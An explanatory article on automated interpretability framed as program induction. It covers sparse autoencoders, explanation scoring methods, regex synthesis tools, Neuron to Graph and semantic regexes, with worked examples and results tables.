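# Automated interpretability as program induction from activation examples

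## What it means to explain a feature with a program

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses software, usually a large language model, to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. The software receives texts or images that activate some part of the network, along with others that don't, and produces a description, most often a short English phrase such as "names of colours". This task closely resembles program induction, an older problem in computer science, where the goal is to find a program that reproduces example pairs of inputs and outputs and also gets new inputs right. Treating a description as a program lets us ask exactly how many descriptions fit the examples, and how often the chosen one correctly predicts the network's response to untried inputs.

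### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes new lists from the previous ones. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. When that number is high, researchers say the neuron fires. The activation also depends on the surrounding text, so a neuron may fire on a word in one sentence but not in another.

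For years, people interpreted neurons by hand. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s examined the units of recurrent networks, an earlier design of language model, and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths or brackets.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so any accurate description of it would have to be a list of unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, so that every neuron helps represent many properties.

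Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, if $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations for one token, the $i$-th entry of the new list is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

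Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The other half of the autoencoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from the new list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt $\mathbf{x}$ and also penalises large entries in the list, which pushes most entries to zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for a single property. In the run they studied most closely, the team obtained 4,096 such units from a layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, lists units for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among them. Autoencoders have since grown, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that they typically have 16,384 to 262,144 units, of which fewer than 1% are usually above zero on any one input.

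For program induction, a feature is any internal quantity of a network that takes a numerical value for each input, such as the activation of a neuron or an SAE unit. The methods in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) likewise apply to any function that maps an input to a single number. What follows does not depend on where the number comes from.

### Subject model, explainer and evaluator

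A quarter of a million features are too many for people to read by hand. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to do the reading instead, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. The team ran 50,000 texts through the subject model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, and kept the 20 texts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4, the explainer, read these texts with the activation of every token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Another copy of GPT-4 then received the explanation and a text without the true activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This method is usually called simulation.

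OpenAI acknowledged that the results were mostly poor. Its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers all 307,200 neurons of the subject model. More than 1,000 received an explanation scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". Nearly all later work keeps the pipeline's three roles, which Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) call subject, explainer and evaluator in *Semantic Regexes*. The evaluator is whatever model or procedure scores a description against measured activations.

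In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the pipeline to SAEs. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text and showed the explainer 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200. When the explainer saw only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that missed the feature's weaker activations. Sampling excerpts from the whole range of strengths sometimes led it to write descriptions too broad to be useful.

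In both pipelines, the explainer is given only texts on which the feature fires, so the only non-activating tokens in its input are those surrounding activating ones. Texts on which the feature never fires are used later, in scoring.

### The induction problem

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, for example all texts with one token singled out, and let $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$ be the feature. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and a finite probing dataset $D \subset X$ on which to record the feature's activations. The dataset then falls into two parts:

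$$P = \{x \in D : f(x) > \tau\}, \qquad N = \{x \in D : f(x) \le \tau\}$$

$P$ is the set of activating examples and $N$ is the set of non-activating examples. A program is a function $p: X \to \{0,1\}$, where 1 is a prediction that the feature fires. A description language $L$ is the set of programs to search. A program is consistent if it returns 1 on everything in $P$ and 0 on everything in $N$. The task is to find a consistent program in $L$ that also predicts correctly outside $D$. The consistent programs form the version space, which may contain one program, many, or none.

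With real features it often holds none. The feature may be polysemantic, or $L$ may be too poor to express what it does, and then the search settles for the program that fits best under some score $s$:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in L} \; s(p; P, N)$$

A program chosen for its fit to certain examples will score better on them than on new ones, so Oikarinen and colleagues ask that descriptions be scored on different inputs from those used to find them. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) follow this practice in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, which studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. A language model writes a Python program to reproduce a head's behaviour, then revises it after seeing where the program did best and worst. The researchers keep whichever version does better on held-out texts.

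*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea in different notation. In that paper, an explanation picks out a set of strings, and it is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on exactly the strings in that set. This is the problem above with $\tau = 0$ and with $p$ as the test for membership. An explanation that a neuron responds to the years 2000 to 2003 is therefore wrong if the neuron doesn't activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza". Either input would be a counterexample, an input on which the program's prediction differs from the feature's measured behaviour.

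The definition of $X$ also has to account for strings, such as dates or contractions, that may span several tokens. Huang and colleagues take the highest activation over all the tokens in the string.

### What the threshold discards

Replacing $f(x)$ with a yes or a no discards how strongly the feature fires, which matters more for some features than others. There is no agreed value for the threshold $\tau$. Huang and colleagues use zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives $10^{-5}$ as the typical cut-off for counting a feature as active. Oikarinen and colleagues formalise the common practice of looking at highly activating inputs by marking a top percentile of activations.

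How well a program explains the same feature can depend on $\tau$, the activation above which the feature counts as firing. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. A computer can check this description without human judgement because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. Of all the tokens on which the feature is active, 81% are Arabic. The figure is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The rule "Arabic script" therefore accounts for nearly every firing with $\tau = 5$, but leaves about a fifth of them unexplained with $\tau = 0$.

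Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no view for SAE features. These features are zero so often that a crude predictor, which outputs the average non-zero activation when it expects a firing and zero otherwise, could capture most of their variance. That seems right, but activation strengths also carry information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders whose features can only be zero or one. These autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations less accurately, so the graded values had held information about the network's state that binary values could not. The binary features were easier to interpret, but after a correction for how often features fire, the ordinary autoencoders' features were slightly more interpretable. Some neurons also encode a property in negative values, which a threshold that counts only positive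 activations treats as inactivity.

A program can return a number instead of a bit. Its score is then the correlation between its outputs and the true activations, as is already done in simulation, rather than the number of right answers.

### Programs and free-text labels

An English label is easy to read but hard to interpret precisely. Huang and colleagues found examples in the 2023 dataset of GPT-4 explanations. One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in a neuron for pizza "and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" does not specify whether the end points are included. Huang and colleagues concluded that an existing formalism with fixed rules of interpretation, such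 as a programming language, might work better.

A label like that does yield predictions once an evaluator reads it and answers yes or no for each input. The program is then, in effect, the label together with the evaluator and its instructions, and a different evaluator may turn the same label into a different program. Code always gives the same answer to the same input without an evaluator. Researchers can run it on a million texts with very little compute and search directly for inputs on which two candidate programs disagree. Hayes and colleagues also replace attention heads in the network with the programs that describe them, which would be impossible with an English description.

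Formal notation can also remove unnecessary detail. Boggust and colleagues take a wordy label about the number 54, which also mentions years, times and the events that such numbers tend to accompany, and reduce it to an expression that matches the string "54". However, an exact language can describe fewer features well. It is easy to write code that matches a string of digits but hard to write code that detects sarcasm, so the choice of $L$ determines in advance which features can have a good description.

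Whatever its language, a program of this kind describes only which texts activate a feature. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that such explanations describe a correlation without explaining the mechanism behind it, and could do badly on unusual texts. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

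### Precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union

Write $A$ for the inputs in the dataset on which the feature fires and $M$ for the inputs on which the program returns 1. Four scores compare the two sets:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A \cup M|}$$

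Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the program predicted. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of firings that are both predicted and real, divided by the number that are predicted, real, or both.

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets fires on the first three. Four candidate descriptions score as follows, with F1 calculated from the paper's figures.

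| Description | Pictures matched | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Neither precision nor recall alone is enough to identify "pet" as the right description. "Dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision, because it makes no false predictions, and "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, because it covers every pet. F1 and IoU are both highest for "pet", and they always rank descriptions in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$.

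The 81% for the Arabic-script feature is a recall in this sense. Bricken and colleagues call it specificity because they treat the feature as a detector of Arabic, whereas here the rule is the predictor and the feature's firings are the ground truth. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 5 increases the rule's recall to 98%. It cannot increase the rule's precision, because the rule still matches the same tokens and the same number or fewer of them count as firings.

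### Detection, fuzzing and clarity

An English label defines the set $M$ only once somebody has decided which inputs it covers. Three common scores use an evaluator model to make that decision.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection, in which an evaluator reads a description of a feature and a series of whole excerpts, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. Their comparisons used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, with the activating ones spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength. The score measures classification accuracy, and guessing earns 0.5. Boggust and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating excerpts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random activating excerpt ranks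 above a random non-activating one.

Fuzzing tests a description at the level of single tokens. Each excerpt has some tokens marked, either the ones on which the feature fired or the wrong ones, and the evaluator has to pick out the correctly marked excerpts. A description that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Fuzzing is also more sensitive to wording. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a description barely changes which features score well on detection but greatly changes how features rank on fuzzing.

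Clarity runs the other way round. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have the evaluator write new texts from the description, run those through the subject model, and compare the activations with those on texts drawn at random from a natural dataset. If $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a text written to the description and $a_n$ its activation on a random one, then

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\, 2 \cdot \Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1 \,\big|$$

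When the written text activates the feature more strongly in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8; when it does so in half of them, clarity is zero. One feature in *FADE* fires on the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". An evaluator that writes about leather belts will barely activate that feature, so clarity is low, even though the description is close enough to do well on natural text. Of the three scores, only clarity uses membership queries, which run a chosen input through the network to see whether the feature fires. Detection and fuzzing reuse stored activations. Boggust and colleagues point out that clarity penalizes descriptions too little when they are slightly too narrow, while detection and fuzzing do so when they are slightly too broad.

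### Six rules and seven words

The following invented example combines these ideas and is small enough to check by eye. The inputs are seven words: *can't*, *CAN'T*, *won't*, *don't*, *cannot*, *can* and *table*. Each word counts as one unit, however it is tokenized. The description language has six rules. A 1 in the table means the rule predicts that the feature fires on that word.

| Rule | can't | CAN'T | won't | don't | cannot | can | table |
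|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: exactly "can't" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2: "can't" in any case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3: starts with lower-case "can" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R4: ends in lower-case "n't" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R5: any negated verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R6: any word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R1 to R4 need only the letters of the word. R5 needs some knowledge of English, and R6 needs nothing.

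Suppose the record so far contains only one example, "can't", and the feature activates on it. All six rules have a 1 in that column, so all six are consistent with the evidence, from the rule that matches a single word to the rule that matches everything.

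## Regular expressions and other text patterns

A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for a set of strings. Programmers use regexes to search text and to check that an input, such as a date or a phone number, has the right form. Ordinary characters match themselves, and a dot matches any single character. An asterisk lets the item before it occur zero or more times. A question mark makes the item before it optional, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

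Five of the six rules about *can't* translate directly into regexes. R1 (exactly "can't") is `can't`, and R2 ("can't" in any case) is `[Cc][Aa][Nn]'[Tt]`, where square brackets list the characters allowed in one position. R3 (starts with lower-case "can") is `can.*`, R4 (ends in lower-case "n't") is `.*n't`, and R6 (any word) is `.*`. R5 (any negated verb) requires listing the verbs, because a regex matches characters, not meanings.

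A computer can check whether a regex matches a text without using a language model, and computer scientists have studied how to infer such patterns from examples since at least the 1970s. Two projects have since applied similar ideas to features. Neuron to Graph builds exact token patterns from a neuron's activations. Semantic regexes give a language model a regex-like notation for describing features.

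### Searching for the smallest pattern

Regex synthesis starts from a set of positive strings, which the regex must match, and a set of negative strings, which it must reject. These correspond to activating and non-activating examples. If no string is in both sets, joining the positive strings with vertical bars always produces a consistent regex, but it matches only those strings. Synthesizers therefore look for a short regex, on the assumption that shorter ones generalise better. Finding the shortest is computationally hard in the worst case.

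The classical tool is AlphaRegex, which Lee, So and Oh built for students of automata theory and presented in *Synthesizing Regular Expressions from Examples for Introductory Automata Assignments* (2016). It tries expressions in order of complexity, which grows with the number of symbols and operators, and returns the first one consistent with the examples. The search begins with a single hole, written □, which marks an unfinished part of an expression. Each step fills a hole with either a letter or a larger shape that has holes of its own: □□ (one part followed by another), □|□ (one part or another) or □* (repetition).

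The number of unfinished expressions grows very fast. With a two-letter alphabet, there are seven ways to fill a hole, counting the empty string and the empty set. If every round fills all the holes, there are up to $7^{2^d-1}$ expressions after $d$ rounds. That is 343 after two rounds, 823,543 after three and about 4.7 trillion after four.

AlphaRegex discards many of them early by checking the two extremes of what an unfinished expression $s$ could become. Filling every hole with a pattern that matches any string gives the over-approximation $\hat{s}$, which matches everything that any completion of $s$ could match. Filling every hole with the empty set, which matches nothing, gives the under-approximation $\check{s}$. Every completion of $s$ matches at least the strings that $\check{s}$ matches. If $L(s)$ is the set of strings that $s$ matches, AlphaRegex discards $s$ when

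$$p \notin L(\hat{s}) \ \text{ for some } p \in P \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \in L(\check{s}) \ \text{ for some } n \in N.$$

In the first case no completion can match the positive string $p$, and in the second every completion must match the negative string $n$, so neither test discards an expression that could have led to a solution.

### A search by hand

In this example, the positive strings are *b*, *ab* and *aab*, and the negative strings are *a* and *bb*. An expression's size is the number of letters, holes, stars, vertical bars and joins between neighbouring parts it contains.

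At size one there are only $a$, which rejects the positive string *b*, and $b$, which rejects *ab*. At size two, $a^*$ rejects *b* and $b^*$ rejects *ab*. From size three onwards the two approximations begin to save work:

| Unfinished expression | Most it could match | Least it must match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\,\square$ | strings starting with *a* | nothing | discard: cannot match *b* |
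| $b\,\square$ | strings starting with *b* | nothing | discard: cannot match *ab* |
| $a \mid \square$ | any string | *a* | discard: always matches *a* |
| $b \mid \square$ | any string | *b* | keep |
| $\square^*\,\square$ | any string | nothing | keep |
| $a^*\,\square$ | any string | nothing | keep |

The first two rows rule out every expression that begins with a fixed letter, however long. Filling the hole in $b \mid \square$ with either letter gives an expression that rejects *ab*. At size four, the last row leads to $a^*a$, which rejects *b*, and to $a^*b$, which matches all three positive strings and neither negative one. The search stops at $a^*b$, the only expression of size four that fits the examples. It matches any number of *a*'s followed by one *b*.

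The list $b \mid ab \mid aab$ also fits all five strings, but its size is 11. The two regexes differ on *aaab*, which $a^*b$ matches and the list does not. The search returned $a^*b$ only because it tries small expressions first.

AlphaRegex penalizes alternation ($\mid$) more than concatenation because patterns made of alternatives are more likely to overfit the examples. It also discards expressions with a redundant part. For example, if 0 is not a positive string, it does not explore $0 \mid \square$, because any expression that fills the hole $\square$ would work as well without the 0.

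Lee and colleagues tried the tool on 25 problems, most of them from textbooks, with between two and nine strings of each kind. It solved all of them, in 6.7 seconds on average. Without the two approximations, the average was 284.8 seconds, and one problem took over an hour instead of 57 seconds. But the problems were small and used only the alphabet {0, 1}, and real text has far more characters.

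### Adding a description to the examples

Examples and descriptions can make up for each other's gaps. *Multi-modal Synthesis of Regular Expressions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a programmer who wanted to match decimal numbers with at most 15 digits before the point and three after it. The programmer's description mentioned a comma instead of a point, and the examples made the correct symbol clear. But none of the examples contained a zero, so they alone could not show whether zeros were allowed.

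Their tool, Regel, uses both. A parser first turns the English into a sketch, which is an unfinished regex whose holes carry hints, such as "contains a number of one to three digits". Regel then fills the holes using a search like AlphaRegex's, and the hints make the approximations tighter. Trying every repeat count in turn would be slow, so Regel uses a constraint solver to narrow the options. Suppose a sketch requires at least $\kappa$ characters followed by at least one more. A positive string of seven characters then implies $\kappa + 1 \le 7$, so the solver can rule out all values of $\kappa$ above 6 at once.

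The team tested Regel on 322 tasks and added two examples after each wrong answer, for up to four rounds. Regel found the intended regex in 80% of the tasks, compared with 26% for the same search using only examples and 43% for a neural network that translated only the English description. The gap was widest on 122 tasks from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where Regel solved 74, the examples-only version solved 18 and the translator solved 3. Many of the failures involved concepts the parser did not support, such as dates. On sketches that both could complete, Regel's search was about ten times as fast as one using AlphaRegex's pruning.

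### Regex synthesis in 2026

Recent systems use neural networks to break the problem into smaller ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to split the positive strings into pieces and group the pieces that probably come from the same part of the regex. It might split *aabbbc* and *aabbcc* each into a run of *a*'s, a run of *b*'s and a run of *c*'s. An ordinary synthesizer then finds a small pattern for each group, and the system joins the patterns end to end.

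Cutting strings into successive pieces works badly when the regex consists of alternatives, as real ones often do. *ReSyn* (Kim, Cheon et al., 2026) therefore splits in two ways. One network cuts strings into successive pieces, another sorts them into groups for separate alternatives, and a third, the router, chooses between the two at each step. In one test, the target was a run of *I*'s or a run of *V*'s, followed by three or four capital letters. ReSyn first separated the run from the letters and then sorted the runs into *I*'s and *V*'s. A fourth network, a small synthesizer, handles the resulting pieces. Together the four networks have only 29.6 million parameters.

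The hardest benchmark contains 1,752 regexes from RegExLib, a collection written by programmers for practical use. The table gives the share of tasks in which each system's regex fitted all the examples provided, and the share in which it also classified every held-out string correctly.

| System | Fits the given examples | All held-out strings right |
|---|---|---|
| Small synthesizer alone | 38.9% | 31.0% |
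| ReSyn | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| ReSyn, given the correct splits | 82.5% | 43.2% |
| ReSyn, keeping 500 candidates | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 90.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-5, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, was not trained for the task, whereas ReSyn's networks were trained on large collections of regexes. Even the better systems failed on held-out strings in 39% to 48% of the cases where they had fitted the examples. Giving ReSyn the correct splits barely helped, so splitting was not the main obstacle on new strings.

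A method can fit more examples and yet generalise worse. When the team replaced the router with a fixed rule that alternates between the two kinds of split, the share of tasks solved on the given examples rose to 73.6%, but the correlation between predicted and true labels on held-out strings fell from 0.59 to 0.49. The fixed rule had broken the problem into such small fragments that the result was little more than a list.

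Held-out strings can also be too easy. The negative strings in these tests are small random edits of positive ones and rarely test the structure of the pattern. In one case a malformed regex had a correlation of 0.90, while ReSyn's answer had 0.82, even though it had the right three alternatives and only slightly wrong digit ranges. Better near misses (negatives that closely resemble positives) would have shown the difference.

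### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) inferred patterns of this kind from the activations of real neurons, using tokens instead of characters. They studied a language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. It uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons from firing at once and so makes neurons with a single meaning more common. For each neuron, they took the 20 training texts that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long, from the public database Neuroscope. They split these texts at random, using ten to build the pattern and ten to test it.

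To illustrate the four steps, suppose a neuron's activation reaches 8 on the last word of "The shop is open every day except".

The first step is pruning, which finds the shortest context that still makes the neuron fire strongly. Let $a(x_{s:e})$ be the activation on the peak token $e$ when the model reads only tokens $s$ to $e$. Starting from the peak token alone, the method adds one earlier token at a time until

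$$\frac{a(x_{s:e})}{a(x_{1:e})} \ge 0.5.$$

If "except" alone gives 1, "day except" gives 3 and "every day except" gives 5, pruning stops there because 5 is more than half of 8.

The next step measures token saliency, meaning how much each remaining token contributes. The method replaces token $k$ with a meaningless padding token and computes the importance

$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{masked}}}{a},$$

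where $a$ is the activation before the replacement and $a_{\text{masked}}$ the activation after it. If masking "every" lowers the activation from 5 to 1, the importance of "every" is 0.8. If masking "day" lowers it only to 4, the importance of "day" is 0.2. In a shorter account of the method, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, set the cut-off at 0.75, so "every" counts as important and "day" does not.

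Substitution then looks for related contexts. DistilBERT, a small helper model, proposes likely replacements for each important token, and the method runs every new phrase through the network under study. It keeps a phrase if its activation is at least half that of the pruned phrase. "Each day except" might pass with an activation of 4, while "last day except" fails with 1. These tests are membership queries, so the method can learn about phrases that do not occur in its ten texts. It makes no further use of the phrases that fail, even though they are ready-made near misses.

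Finally, the method stores all the surviving phrases in a trie, a tree in which each path spells out one sequence, running backwards from the activating token. An important token gets its own node, and an unimportant one becomes an ignore node, which matches any token. The invented neuron's trie has "except" at the top, then an ignore node, then "every" and "each" as two branches. To predict whether the neuron fires on a word, a program looks for that word at the top level and follows the preceding words down the tree. If it reaches the end of a path, it returns the activation stored there; otherwise it returns zero.

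Written as a regex over tokens, this trie is `(every|each) . except`. A trie can express sequence, alternatives and a one-token wildcard, but not repetition. This matters for some of the neurons the team found. One in layer 4 responds to a page about reptiles followed, at varying distances, by the ending "idae", as in the scientific name for geckos. The trie needs a separate path for each distance, although the team's diagrams hide this by leaving out the ignore nodes. Another neuron fires on almost any sequence that repeats an earlier one. A trie can only list the repeats found in the examples used to build it. Even an ordinary regex cannot express the general rule, because matching it requires storing an arbitrary earlier string.

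The researchers compared the tries with two simple baselines. The token lookup table records the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. The n-gram lookup table matches only when both the token and the five tokens before it are the same. A neuron counts as firing when its activation exceeds half of its maximum. The results table gives the mean F1 on firing tokens.

| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Token lookup | N-gram lookup |
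|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Neuron to Graph does best in every layer. In layer 0, token lookup has high recall (0.89) but low precision (0.45), since a word that fires in one context often does not fire in another. The n-gram table has the opposite problem (0.13 recall, 0.97 precision). Neuron to Graph's tries are between the two, with 0.84 recall and 0.67 precision, but their precision falls to 0.38 by layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute this to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express. Ten texts do not contain all those words, and a trie can match only the words it has stored.

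Even these scores probably overstate the method's performance. The test texts come from the same top 20 as the texts used to build the tries, so every one contains a strong activation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weak activations, as Foote and colleagues acknowledge, or about false alarms on ordinary text. The choice of model also helped, because SoLU makes neurons easier to describe.

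Exact patterns do have practical advantages, since a program can search and compare them. Building a trie for every neuron in the model took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, and comparing the tries revealed 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behaviour. For some polysemantic neurons, the graph also separates the different patterns that activate them. One neuron's graph has three separate pieces, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

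### The grammar of semantic regexes

Foote and colleagues suggested matching abstract concepts as well as exact tokens. The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues do this by adding meaning to the notation. To design the language, the team read through thousands of features and added a construct whenever a recurring pattern called for one. There are three basic units:

- A symbol matches an exact string: `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
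- A lexeme matches the forms of a word: `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches members of a category: `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Four further constructs modify or combine them:

- A context restricts where a pattern applies: `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".
- Patterns in sequence must follow one another: `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "6 p.m."
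- A vertical bar gives alternatives: `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either word.
- A question mark makes a part optional: `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

With a field, the rule that defeated ordinary regexes, R5, becomes `[:field negated verb:]`.

A standard pipeline generates the descriptions. The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, receives a definition of the language, a few worked examples and the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly. It then writes a short explanation followed by a semantic regex.

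The notation also gives a rough measure of how complicated a feature is. Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 features per layer and found that descriptions of features in later layers have more parts and fields. Neuron to Graph's falling scores also suggest that features in later layers are more complicated, although the two projects studied different models.

### Semantic regexes against free text

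Boggust and colleagues compared their language with two ways of producing free-text labels. The first follows OpenAI's original pipeline and shows the explainer five texts with a number for each token. The second follows Paulo and colleagues and shows it 20 texts with the activating tokens marked. The comparison covered 100 SAE features per layer of GPT-2 Small and of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. The mean scores for GPT-2 were:

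| Score | Semantic regex | Free text, 20 marked texts | Free text, 5 numbered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Purity measures how well the evaluator's judgements separate activating texts from random ones, emphasizing the avoidance of false matches. Faithfulness compares the description with what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature and when they switch it off.

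Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes perform on par with free text. This is fair for clarity, but the better free-text method scores higher on the other four measures, and its lead in detection and purity is larger on Gemma. Their statistical test allows semantic regexes to be up to 5% worse. Semantic regexes passed it for clarity on all three sets of features, but for detection on only one. The constrained notation seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, though it beats the older free-text method on clarity and usually on detection.

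In return, semantic regexes are shorter and more repeatable than free-text descriptions. Their median length is 41 characters, against 139 for the free-text method with 20 marked texts and 55 for the one with five numbered texts. The team also described the same features several times from different random samples of their activating texts. Semantic regexes came out identical only 33.6% of the time, but free text did so even less often: 12.2% with five numbered texts and 0.0% with 20 marked ones. This comparison somewhat understates how repeatable free text is, because English has many ways of saying the same thing. For example, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" count as different even if they predict the same activations.

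A study with 24 AI experts from the researchers' own organisation tested whether the notation helps readers. Participants read three descriptions of each kind, and for each description wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. For 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the semantic regex.

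A free-text label for one feature described "expected to" and added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant read this remark as a condition and wrote a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the feature fired on it. The semantic regex contained only the phrase, without the remark. In other cases, the shorter description was worse. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote just "Monday", which activates the feature weakly, while the longer English label led them to write whole sentences that activated it more strongly. The team had chosen features with accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study shows how well people understand good descriptions, not how often a pipeline produces them.

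### How far the analogy with synthesis holds

Semantic regexes are produced in the same way as free-text labels but in a different notation, even though they look like the output of a synthesizer. As with an English label, the meaning of a field or a context depends on how the evaluator interprets it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. A reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too. Models also sometimes misread the notation, having learned it from a brief definition.

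Even symbols are not fully exact, because the language doesn't specify whether they are case-sensitive. The explainer sometimes writes `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes adds "Fruit" as an alternative. In the six-rule example, `[:symbol can't:]` could mean R1 or R2, which give different results for "CAN'T".

The explainer also has less evidence than a regex synthesizer usually does. It sees ten activating texts, all from the top of the activation range, and none on which the feature is inactive. In the search by hand, removing the two negative strings would have made $(a \mid b)^*$ a valid answer, since it matches every string of *a*'s and *b*'s and is no longer than $a^*b$. For this reason, Barbone, Pertseva and colleagues, in *Regex+*, call synthesis from positive strings alone an unsolved challenge. A language model is unlikely to answer "any text", since it can draw on what it learned in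 training about which descriptions are plausible, but that knowledge doesn't come from the feature.

The largest difference is that the semantic regex pipeline doesn't require the description to fit the examples. AlphaRegex rejects a candidate that gets a single string wrong. Work that uses language models to infer ordinary regexes keeps the same standard, at least as an instruction. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) prompts the model for an expression that matches all the positive strings and rejects all the negative ones. A semantic regex is kept even if it fails to match one of the ten texts the explainer based it on. The evaluator scores it afterwards, but the score isn't used to revise it.

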